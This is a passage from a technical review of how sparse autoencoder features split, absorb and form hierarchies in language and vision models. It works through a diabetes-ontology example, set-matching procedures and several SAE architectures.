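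Larger SAE dictionaries are more complete, but their features are often less atomic. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn a feature for each of the nine combinations and use only one to represent the square. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E.

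Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. The study also covered only two fairly small models and no very large SAEs.

Ontologies contain combinations too, such as meningococcal meningitis, which has two parents in SNOMED CT. A small dictionary might use a feature for each parent, while a larger one might have a single feature for the disease. Neither is wrong, but only the larger dictionary would have a feature that matches the disease one-to-one. Leask and colleagues measured how well single features predicted labels in eight datasets and found that the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task. An ontology has both general and specific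 concepts, so no single size is likely to suit all of it.

### Measuring how a feature splits

A cosine similarity between two features can't show that three features have replaced one. In November 2026, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proposed comparing whole dictionaries with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Each feature gets a weight, which is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. Moving weight from feature $j$ in one dictionary to feature $k$ in another is cheap if the two activate on the same tokens:

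$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}{\sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}[f_\ell^2]}, \qquad \rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j\, g_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[g_k^2]}}, \qquad \text{cost}_{jk} = 2\,(1 - \rho_{jk})$$

Here $f_j$ and $g_k$ are the two features' activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. An algorithm then finds an efficient way to move all the weight, with a small penalty that keeps the solution stable. The result is the share of each feature's weight that goes to each feature in the other dictionary.

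In the diabetes example, suppose a large dictionary has two more features besides A. Feature B fires on 36 type 1 spans and 4 unrelated ones, and feature C fires on 35 spans that don't specify a type and 5 unrelated ones. No two of these features fire on the same span. A small dictionary has a feature D, which fires on exactly the 200 spans where A, B or C fires, with equal strength on each. Then 60% of D's weight goes to A (120 of 200 spans), 20% to B and 20% to C.

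For a clean split like this, $\rho$ is the square root of the share, which gives 0.77 for A and 0.45 for each of B and C. A search for similar features with a cut-off of 0.7 would find A but miss B and C. These shares are exact only when D, A, B and C are the only features compared, because other features in a full dictionary can take some of the weight.

Real correspondences between features can be stronger in one direction than the other. Suvorikova and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a small language model trained on children's stories. Two of the SAEs each had a feature whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of one feature's weight went to the other, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the other's weight. Calling the two features either the same or different would be misleading.

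The shares also depend on the text. For selected features, Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether the shares were equal in stories about animals and stories about families, and rejected equality in 91 of 120 tests. They warn that a high share doesn't prove that two features have the same meaning or effect on the model's output. For ontology matching, the method is most useful for tracing what happens to a feature as the dictionary grows. The comparison should use the same kind of text as the labels.

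### Matching a concept to a set of features

If several features share a concept, the obvious remedy is to match the concept to all of them together. Klotz and colleagues developed a procedure for this, called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). It treats a set of features as firing wherever at least one of its members fires, and builds the set one feature at a time:

1. Start with an empty set, and mark every span to which the concept applies as uncovered.
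2. Score each feature as a detector of the uncovered spans, and pick the best one.
3. Add the feature to the set, and compute the set's F1 for the whole concept.
4. If F1 has not risen, remove the feature again and stop.
5. Otherwise, mark the spans on which the feature fires as covered and return to step 2, until the set reaches its maximum size.

Scoring features against the spans not yet covered produces a set of features that complement each other. Taking the features with the highest individual scores could produce several that all fire on type 2 diabetes.

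Step 2 uses a version of F1 called $F_\beta$. With $TP$ correct firings, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed spans,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

Klotz and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$, which makes a false alarm count four times as much as a miss. This weighting makes sense because a later feature can cover missed spans but can't remove false alarms.

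The table shows the procedure for the diabetes concept, which applies to 200 spans. The candidates include A, B, C and the broad feature from the earlier example, which fires on all 200 diabetes spans and 180 others. The middle columns give each feature's $F_{0.5}$ for the uncovered spans.

| Round | Uncovered spans | A | B | C | Broad feature | Added to the set | F1 of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
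| 1 | 200 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 | A | 0.69 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.28 | B | 0.81 |
| 3 | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.17 | C | 0.91 |
| 4 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | none | 0.91 |

In the fourth round, the broad feature would cover the remaining 19 diabetes spans but add at least 161 false alarms. F1 would fall to 0.69 or lower, so the procedure stops. The final set of features fires on 181 of the 200 diabetes spans and on 19 unrelated spans.

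If step 2 used ordinary F1 ($\beta = 1$), the broad feature would narrowly beat feature A in the first round (0.690 to 0.688). Because the broad feature covers every diabetes span, the other features could add nothing, and the procedure would stop at 0.69. Klotz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data, where selecting by F1 gave high scores with one feature but stopped improving sooner.

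Anyone implementing FBMP should follow the paper's algorithm, not its formula for the matching score. The formula combines the features with a logical AND, so the set would fire only where all its members do, and A, B and C never all fire in the same place.

Building sets of features also creates more opportunities for chance matches than choosing single features, so the separate reporting set and the control dictionary matter even more.

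### How well sets match in practice

Klotz and colleagues tested FBMP on image encoders, so their results may not carry over to text. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2. The concepts were 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and 80 kinds of everyday object. For every type of SAE, sets of up to three features matched the concepts better than single features. But all the sets did much worse than a logistic regression probe on the original embeddings, so the splitting of concepts across features explains only part of the gap between features and probes.

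Even an untrained SAE scored higher as its dictionary grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE that had gone through the same matching procedure. After this correction, the best dictionary size for the bird attributes in CLIP was 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. These sizes are a poor guide for language models, because the bird dataset is small and the larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs seem to have overfitted to it.

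The JumpReLU SAEs showed a clearer sign of splitting. From 512 features upwards, their set scores rose with dictionary size while their single-feature scores slowly fell. The larger dictionaries seem to have kept the information about the attributes but spread it over more features.

The features in a set must complement each other. For objects in CLIP, Klotz and colleagues compared FBMP with taking the ten features with the highest individual F1 scores. With a Matryoshka SAE of 2,048 features, the corrected score was 0.40 for FBMP and 0.16 for the simpler method.

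A set can also contain too many features to be meaningful. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. They suggest that an SAE hasn't properly learned an attribute that needs so many. If each feature fired on only one span, a large enough set could match any concept perfectly. Studies should therefore report the size of each set and give coverage separately for single features and for sets.

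*A is for Absorption* (2024) found evidence of splitting in text models too. It trained probes on Google's Gemma Scope SAEs to detect a token's first letter using only a fixed number of features. Allowing two features instead of one raised F1 sharply for the letter L but hardly changed it for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs. However, the probe test is less specific than FBMP because a probe can give a feature a negative weight. The second feature might therefore raise F1 by cancelling the first one's false positives rather than by detecting other tokens that start with the letter.

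Splitting can also lower other single-feature scores. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores features by their weights and their role in the model's attention mechanism, and shows that a feature representing part of a concept would get only a fraction of an unsplit feature's score.

A set match is weaker evidence than a single-feature match, even if the F1 is the same. The researcher used the labels to choose which features to combine, so the match doesn't show that the model groups them. A dictionary with good features for type 2 diabetes, asthma and wrist fractures would match the invented concept "type 2 diabetes, asthma or wrist fracture" just as well as A, B and C match diabetes. Researchers can check for this by matching sets of features to random groups of concepts, with the same number of members and similar frequencies as the real groups. If real parent concepts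 score no higher than random groups, their set matches show only that the child concepts have features.

Bricken and colleagues found that the features from a split usually point in similar directions. So if A, B and C are much closer in direction to each other than to other disease features, the dictionary has probably divided something the model treats as related.

### When a feature is broader than the concept

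FBMP can't help when a feature is broader than the concept. Klotz and colleagues matched features to the attribute "orange upperparts", but three of the four images that activated them most showed birds with orange underparts. The features seem to represent orange plumage anywhere on the bird, and adding more features would not make them more specific.

One way to narrow a feature that is broader than a concept is to count only inputs on which other features fire too. Zhang and colleagues tried this on several kinds of data. In an SAE trained on embeddings of sentences from Yelp reviews, the best single feature for one-star reviews had an F1 of 0.541, and requiring three features to fire together raised it to 0.590. For photos of tench, a type of fish, requiring five features raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768.

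Gemma-2-2B has one feature for forms of the word "add" and another for verbs related to sorting. Both fired on words meaning add, insert or delete, and a rule describing that group had an F1 of 0.94. But some other combinations of features had no apparent meaning, even though the features often fired together. Each extra condition can also reduce recall. Across the images and reviews, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single feature in a TopK SAE, so it is worth checking whether another SAE already has a narrow enough feature.

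The other option is to broaden the concept. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) tried this before SAEs became common, in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, a study of an early language model from Google. They grouped about 210,000 words from news text into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their activations in the model's last layer. A cluster counted as aligned with a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to that category. About 30% of the clusters aligned with a fine-grained part-of-speech tag, and only 3.9% with a WordNet category. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the share of clusters that aligned with a tag rose to 50%.

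They concluded that BERT had learned coarser categories than the fine-grained tags. That is plausible, but merging the tags into any nine groups would have produced some of the increase. Merging can never lower the share of matching clusters, because a cluster that is 90% one fine tag is also at least 90% the coarse tag that contains it. A fairer test would compare this increase with the one from merging the same tags at random into nine groups of similar size.

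The 90% rule also doesn't measure recall, so it can't distinguish a cluster that covers a whole category from one that covers only part of it. BERT had one cluster for decimal numbers in percentages and another for those in sums of money. Both aligned with the tag for cardinal numbers, although each covered only part of it. Human annotators found 87% of a sample of 279 clusters meaningful, so many clusters that matched no tag had a meaning the tags didn't describe.

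Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, extended the method to seven models and a wide range of categories. Between 43.6% and 72.4% of the clusters aligned with some category. The two multilingual models scored highest, partly because many of their clusters matched short sequences of letters, which is another reason to report results separately for each type of concept. Sajjad and colleagues found that the number of clusters had little effect on their results, whereas dictionary size clearly affects SAEs.

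FBMP can broaden a concept more flexibly if the roles are reversed, so that the target is the set of spans on which a feature fires and the candidates are the ontology's concepts. For example, a feature might fire on 105 spans about type 2 diabetes, 35 about type 1 and 10 unrelated ones. Its F1 would be 0.78 for type 2 diabetes, 0.80 for diabetes in general, and 0.90 for types 1 and 2 together. The feature would seem to represent diabetes of a stated type, which the ontology doesn't list as a concept.

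The reversed procedure also helps distinguish a broad feature from a polysemantic one. If the concepts it selects are closely related in the ontology, the feature is probably broad. If it selects unrelated concepts such as diabetes and wrist fractures, the feature is either polysemantic or represents something the two share in the text, such as a section heading.

### Is the split along the ontology's lines?

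Features A, B and C divide diabetes as the ontology does, but an SAE could just as well divide it by wording. Suppose another large dictionary has features P, Q and R, which fire on "diabetes", "diabetic" and "DM" respectively. Together they fire on the same 200 spans as A, B and C, in the same proportions. Like A, P fires on 110 diabetes spans and 10 unrelated ones, but its diabetes spans are 66 type 2, 23 type 1 and 21 unspecified.

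The two sets have the same F1 for diabetes, and so do A and P on their own. Scores for the child concepts show the difference. The table compares both dictionaries with the small one that contains feature D.

| Dictionary | Best feature for diabetes | Best set for diabetes | Best feature for type 2 | Best feature for type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one feature (D) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
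| Large, split by type (A, B, C) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Large, split by wording (P, Q, R) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The best single feature for diabetes scores lower in both large dictionaries than in the small one, while the best set of features scores the same, which indicates that the concept has split across several features. If the scores for the child concepts rise in the large dictionaries, the split follows the ontology. If they stay low, the features probably divide the concept in some other way, and the researcher should count how often each feature fires on each wording, section heading and type of document.

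Wording and meaning are often correlated. "T2DM" always means type 2 diabetes, so a feature that fires only on this abbreviation would seem to follow the ontology. To separate wording from meaning, the researcher can look only at spans where the word is "diabetes" but the rest of the note makes the type clear. If feature A still fires on type 2 and not on type 1, it follows the meaning. The researcher can also do the reverse, keeping the type constant and varying the wording.

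Researchers can repeat this comparison for every concept at several dictionary sizes. This requires SAEs trained on the same layer and data, for instance with each dictionary twice as large as the last. Sparsity should stay constant because it also affects splitting. For each concept, the researcher takes the scores of the best feature and the best set, subtracts the corresponding scores of an untrained SAE of the same size, and plots the results against dictionary size. If both scores start low and rise together, the larger dictionaries have probably added a feature that the smaller ones lacked. If both fall, the concept may have split into more features than the maximum set size allows, or the larger dictionaries may represent it less well.

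The sweep needs at least two seeds at each dictionary size. If the best feature for diabetes scores 0.91 with one seed and 0.69 with another at the same size, a similar drop between two sizes is not evidence of splitting. With a Matryoshka SAE, the researcher can run a version of the sweep by scoring the nested dictionaries, without training a separate SAE for each size. Some apparent splits may also involve absorption. Feature C, which fires only when the type is unspecified, could be a general diabetes feature that fails to fire when a feature for a specific type does.

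## Testing whether features follow the ontology's hierarchy

If features follow an ontology's is-a relations, a general feature should fire wherever a more specific one does. For example, every case of type 2 diabetes is also a case of diabetes, so the feature for diabetes should fire wherever the feature for type 2 diabetes fires. Many SAEs fail this test, even when each feature seems to have a clear meaning on its own. The usual reason is feature absorption, where the general feature does not fire on cases that a more specific one covers.

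### The test on the diabetes example

In the earlier example, the large dictionary had feature A for type 2 diabetes, B for type 1 and C for diabetes of unspecified type. C never fires on the same span as A, and it fires on only 35 of the 200 diabetes spans, a recall of 0.18. Someone reading the text that activates C would still probably name the feature "diabetes", because they would see that word repeatedly. Feature D, from the small dictionary, fires wherever A, B or C does.

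| Candidate feature for diabetes | F1, most specific labels only | F1, ancestor labels added | Share of A's firings where it also fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

With only the most specific labels, C looks like the better match, because only the 40 unspecified spans are labeled "diabetes mellitus". Adding each label's ancestors reverses the result. A feature whose F1 drops sharply when ancestors are added may be affected by absorption, and checking for this requires no new data.

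The last column is the hierarchy test itself. For a parent feature $p$ and a child feature $c$ with activations $f_p$ and $f_c$, it measures

$$\text{implication}(p, c) = P(f_p > 0 \mid f_c > 0)$$

This score penalizes a parent feature for not repeating the child feature's errors. Feature A fires on 10 spans unrelated to diabetes. A perfect diabetes feature would not fire on them, so it would score only 0.92, while D scores 1.00 because it also fires on those spans. It is fairer to count only the spans where the child concept applies. If the same feature is the best match for both parent and child, the score is always 1 and therefore uninformative. A parent feature that fires on a fifth of all text will score about 0.20 even with unrelated children, so the score needs to be compared with the parent feature's overall firing rate. Many SNOMED CT concepts have several parents, and each parent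 needs its own test.

### Why sparsity makes general features go silent

The earlier calculation for feature splitting also explains absorption. In that calculation, type 2 diabetes was $d + t$, the sum of a direction for diabetes and one for type 2, and using a single combined feature lowered the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41.

An SAE can make this saving and still keep a feature for diabetes. All it has to do is mix some of $d$ into the type 2 feature and turn the diabetes feature down by the same amount. If the type 2 feature points along $t + \delta d$, scaled to length one, then rebuilding $d + t$ costs

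$$\underbrace{(1 - \delta)}_{\text{diabetes feature}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}}_{\text{type 2 feature}}$$

The penalty falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, where the diabetes feature does not activate, and the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. If type 1 also has its own direction, absorbing both types lowers the total penalty on the 200 diabetes spans from 360 to 266. The dictionary still has three features, and one of them still appears to represent "diabetes".

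The encoder can easily learn this exception. If the diabetes feature's encoder weights are $d - t$, the feature's score is $(d - t) \cdot d = 1$ on text about diabetes in general and $(d - t) \cdot (d + t) = 0$ on text about type 2.

David Chanin and colleagues named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss in an SAE whose directions may have any length. They also produced it in a very small experiment, training an SAE with four features on vectors generated from four perpendicular directions. The SAE recovered all four directions when they occurred independently. When one direction (the child) could occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's feature fired only if the child was absent.

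Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent's feature still fired alongside the child, but at 0.22 instead of 1.00, and it did not fire if the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 if both were present. This last case matters for ontologies because things can occur together without an is-a relation. For example, metformin nearly always accompanies diabetes in medical notes, so a metformin feature could absorb part of the diabetes direction even though a drug isn't a kind of disease.

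Switching to a TopK SAE doesn't remove the incentive. A similar experiment with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, gave the same pattern.

Sparsity can also remove the children instead of the parent. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this different outcome, in which a family such as fruit, apple, banana and pear collapses into one shared direction. If $k$ children are active at once, using only the shared direction saves $k - 1$ active features but loses what is specific to each child, an error of $\alpha^2$ per child. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, the shared direction is cheaper when

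$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

In a dictionary like that, the parent concept would have a good match and its children would have none, so the hierarchy test could not be run.

### Absorption in real language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models with the first-letter task, which has a simple hierarchy because the token "short" always starts with S. In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one Gemma Scope SAE has a feature that detects tokens starting with S at an F1 of 0.81. That feature doesn't fire on "short", but another feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", does.

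The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along the S direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but had almost no effect when the researchers had already removed the S component from its direction. So the information about the letter was still there, in a feature that seems to represent only the word.

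To measure how often this happens, they used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Train a probe to detect the letter from the model's activations.
2. Find the feature that best detects the letter, or several features if the letter has split.
3. Collect the tokens that the probe gets right but on which none of these features fires.
4. Estimate how much switching off each remaining feature would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters.
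5. Count the token as absorbed if one feature has by far the largest effect and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure probably understates the problem, because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature still fires weakly.

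Step 4 is a problem for medical concepts, since it requires a prompt that the model answers with a single token. It also stops working in Gemma-2-2B's later layers, after the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. Chanin and colleagues suggest replacing it with the share of the probe's direction that a feature supplies:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{f_j(x)\,(v_j \cdot w)}{x \cdot w}$$

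Here $v_j$ is the feature's direction and $w$ is the probe's. In the diabetes example with full absorption, feature A's share of the diabetes direction on type 2 spans would be 1, showing that the dictionary kept the general concept but moved it into A. If no feature had a large share, the dictionary would have lost the concept.

Zhang and colleagues simplified the measure further in their study of first letters. They count a token as absorbed if a child feature fires on it and no parent feature does, which requires only labels and activations. In a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features, 40 of them active per token, 35% of one letter's tokens were absorbed. With 160 active features per token, the probability that the parent fires when the child does rose from 0.41 to 0.91. The simpler measure can't show that the child feature carries the parent's direction, but it is practical for thousands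 of is-a pairs.

Allowing more active features helps a lot, but it lowers precision in the Gemma Scope SAEs, as it did on synthetic data. Chanin and colleagues found that the best setting varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs. An ontology that mixes common parents with rare children may also lack a single best setting.

### Measuring a whole hierarchy of features

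Implication is only one property a hierarchy should have. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, drew up a fuller list and tested SAEs against it. They studied encodings of images, so their results may not hold for text, but the scores apply to any SAE. Four of them use activations:

| Score | Formula | What a high value means |
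|---|---|---|
| Implication | $P(f_p > 0 \mid f_c > 0)$ | the parent fires when the child does |
| Dominance | $P(f_p \ge f_c \mid f_p > 0,\ f_c > 0)$ | the parent fires at least as strongly as the child |
| Refinement | $P(\max_c f_c > 0 \mid f_p > 0)$ | when the parent fires, some child usually does too |
| Correlation | Spearman correlation of $f_p$ with $\max_c f_c$, where any child fires | parent and children grow stronger together |

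In the diabetes example, C scores 0 on both implication and refinement as the parent of A and B. D scores 1 on implication and 0.80 on refinement, since A or B fires on 160 of its 200 spans. Refinement shouldn't reach 1 here, because some text doesn't state the type.

The features must also be interpretable, siblings should resemble each other, and children should be more specific than their parents. Grandien and colleagues test specificity by computing the similarity among the images that activate each feature. A child passes if its images are more alike than its parent's.

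They trained six types of SAE, with about 6,100 features each, on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image positions of Gemma-4 E2B, which handles both images and text. The six were an ordinary TopK SAE, two kinds of Matryoshka SAE, EWG-SAE (which puts different sparsity penalties on different groups of features), a matching-pursuit SAE (which picks features one at a time to explain what is left over) and H-SAE (which has a fixed two-level structure). For all but H-SAE, they had to infer the hierarchy, which they did by linking two features if the parent fired on at least 90% of the child's activity, then removing tiny groups and features with too many children.

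The results for CLIP, averaged over three seeds, were mostly shallow:

| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 0 |

The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels is trained to reconstruct its input with 64 active features, then 128, and so on. It was the only one with a substantial third level, but some of that depth may come from near-duplicate features. At the top level, a feature and its closest sibling hardly overlapped (a Jaccard score of 0.07), while at the lower levels the score was between 0.46 and 0.49. About 1,700 features overlapped with a sibling by more than half. Medical ontologies are many levels deep, so two levels of features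 could reproduce only a small part of their structure.

Because the 90% rule admits only pairs that already pass the implication test, these hierarchies contain almost no cases in which the parent is inactive while the child is active. They did show a softer form of absorption, in which both were active but a stronger child often went with a weaker parent. The average correlation between parent and child activations was positive for every type of SAE, but each type had a substantial number of families with a negative correlation. Matryoshka training made completely inactive parents less common but did not remove the softer form of absorption.

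Soft absorption affects ontology matching because the threshold determines whether a weakly firing parent feature counts as active. In the experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the parent feature that fired at 0.22 alongside its child passes the implication test at a threshold of zero but fails on all those inputs at 0.5. The test is worth running both at zero and at the threshold that produced the parent's match.

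Correlation is better evidence of soft absorption than dominance. Dominance compares the raw activations of two features, which may be on different scales. A child feature can also be stronger than its parent for reasons other than soft absorption. In an example from Grandien and colleagues, a model may have higher confidence that something is an egg than that it came from a chicken.

That example also shows that these hierarchies follow is-a relations only loosely, since it includes three links that an ontology would not. The egg feature sits below the chicken feature, next to roosters and hens, although an egg isn't a kind of chicken. Angels appear among the birds, presumably because of their wings, and a feature for "pool" covers both swimming pools and billiards tables.

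Grandien and colleagues checked some of their scores against the hierarchy that organises the 1,000 classes of the image collection ImageNet, treating class membership as a feature's activation. In 94% of parent–child pairs, the child's images were more alike than the parent's, and the average similarity between siblings was 0.86. So the scores for specificity and sibling similarity do respond to a real hierarchy. The check didn't test whether SAE features follow ImageNet's classes. It also couldn't validate the implication score, because an image of a child class belongs to the parent class by definition.

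### SAEs designed to keep the parent active

Matryoshka SAEs use the reconstruction loss to discourage absorption. Suppose the diabetes feature is in the smallest nested dictionary and the type 2 feature is only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct type 2 spans without the type 2 feature, so the diabetes feature must fire on them. Its activation is the same in the larger dictionaries, so it fires there too. In a test with known parent and child features, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE's parent feature stopped firing when a child was active, and that the Matryoshka SAE avoided this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Matryoshka SAEs also had substantially less absorption than other designs on Gemma-2-2B in the SAEBench tests.

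A Matryoshka SAE's protection against absorption depends on which of its nested dictionaries contain the features. If diabetes and type 2 diabetes are both in the smallest dictionary, nothing prevents one from absorbing the other. The SAE also doesn't label which features are parents of which, so the researcher still has to work that out.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces H-SAE, which builds the parent-child relation into the architecture. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE of child features, which runs only when the parent is among the most active top-level features. At most one child per parent is active at a time. The top-level features must also reconstruct the input reasonably well by themselves, which discourages them from serving only to turn on their small SAEs. On layer 20 of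 Gemma-2-2B, H-SAE showed less absorption on the first-letter task than an ordinary TopK SAE, and absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size. H-SAE also used more similar features for translations of the same sentence. Between English and French, the eight strongest features differed by 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 16, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

Grandien and colleagues found that H-SAE did badly on images. Its child features almost never represented anything more specific than their parents, and often had no clear meaning. Their H-SAE had only 361 top-level features, while Muchane and colleagues used thousands, so either the size or the type of data could explain why the image results were worse than the text results. The text results are also less rigorous, since the evidence that children refine their parents comes from inspecting examples. Some of those examples would fail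 against an ontology, such as a marriage feature with children for engagement and divorce, and a San Francisco Bay Area feature with a child for Stanford.

H-SAE's implication score is 1 by construction, so it would pass the test whatever features it learned. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high score can be misleading even when it isn't guaranteed. The paper describes a feature in GPT-2 Small that fired on 20% of tokens without any apparent meaning. Many specific features fired only when it did, so it passed as the parent of all of them. Another feature responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". One of its supposed children fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", always in places where the time feature happened to be weakly active.

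Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on directions. They train a probe for the child feature's activations and take its direction $w_c$ as the true direction of the child's meaning. With $v_p$ and $v_c$ as the directions of the two features, all of length one, the pair's score is

$$S(p, c) = \min(w_c \cdot v_c,\; w_c \cdot v_p)$$

Both features have to help rebuild the child's meaning. The score was high for the time feature's genuine children and low for the meaningless parent and the political words.

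Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE assigns each child feature to one parent and lets it activate only when that parent is active. Each level must improve on the reconstruction from the levels above, and training moves unused children to parents that need more of them. On GPT-2 Small, a Tree SAE with 24,000 features had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka SAE, and both had less than a TopK SAE. Many more of its parent–child pairs met both conditions than in the other designs, but this comparison favours Tree SAE because Cao and colleagues designed it around those conditions. Tree SAE also had more unused features than the other designs.

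H-SAE and Tree SAE give each feature only one parent, which suits parts of WordNet better than SNOMED CT. Meningococcal meningitis has two parents in SNOMED CT, so a tree must either leave out one relation or learn the disease twice. A Matryoshka SAE is probably the safer choice for matching an existing ontology. It has the best record on absorption in text models, and it doesn't force particular pairs of features to fire together, so the implication test is still informative.

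### Would a larger ordinary SAE be enough?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that ordinary SAEs recover both levels once they are large enough. If so, special designs may be unnecessary. The paper assumes that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features, only a few of which are active at a time. It proves that larger SAEs then recover more of these features, starting with the most common, provided the SAEs allow the right number of active features.

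A version of the theorem covers families of one parent and two children, where the parent is active whenever a child is. If a dictionary has $m$ features, it has room for about $m/3$ such families. The theorem guarantees that it recovers when all three members of a family are active if

$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the family occurs, $T(n)$ is the combined frequency of all families after the $n$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. Rare families come last, much as rare features did in the earlier tests on synthetic data.

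The theory also predicts that a parent feature can disappear and then return as the dictionary grows. If the dictionary has one feature for a parent and its two children, the best feature fires on the whole family. If it has two, the best features are one for each child, each including the parent's direction, so no feature fires on the whole family. If it has three, the parent gets its own feature again.

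Peng and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They used hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level of all three, the average F1 was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. The table shows the recall of the best feature for the beginning "a" on four of its children:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
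|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire in place of the parent feature in most of its cases. Breaking a parent's recall down by child like this is a good way to look for absorption in an ontology, because a weak parent feature tends to miss some cases of every child, while one affected by absorption misses almost all cases of a few children.

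The SAEs in these rows also differed in their number of active features per text, which was 32 for the smaller ones and 128 for the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too strict a limit on active features may be the main cause, which agrees with the sharp improvement Zhang and colleagues saw between 40 and 160 active features. A researcher who finds absorption should therefore try allowing more active features before training a bigger dictionary.

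This theory and the argument that sparsity causes absorption seem to contradict each other, but they make different assumptions about how strongly parents and children are active. Let $z_p$ and $z_c$ be the true strengths of parent and child. Absorption relies on the identity

$$z_p\,d + z_c\,t = (z_p - \delta z_c)\,d + z_c\,(t + \delta d)$$

The new strength of the parent, $z_p - \delta z_c$, can't be negative, because SAE activations can't be. If parent and child are always equally strong, as in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, full absorption never requires a negative value. Peng and colleagues assume that the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent. Absorption would then make reconstruction worse, with no offsetting benefit if the SAE is allowed enough active features.

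The dominance requirement therefore does not prevent absorption. If a model's general concepts were always at least as strong as its specific ones, an SAE could absorb the general ones without losing accuracy. Nobody has yet measured which assumption fits medical concepts in a language model. Peng and colleagues also leave the question open for the token-level activations on which most SAEs are trained, and they suggest testing those next.

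### Hierarchy in the geometry of activations

Kiho Park and colleagues looked for the hierarchy in the directions that language models use to represent categories and their members. In Muchane and colleagues' summary of the result, the vector for a specific concept is the sum of the vector for the general concept and a vector for what distinguishes the two, so "corgi" is "dog" plus "corgi, given that it is a dog". The second vector is at right angles to the first, and the differences between breeds lie together in a small subspace. H-SAE is built with the same structure.

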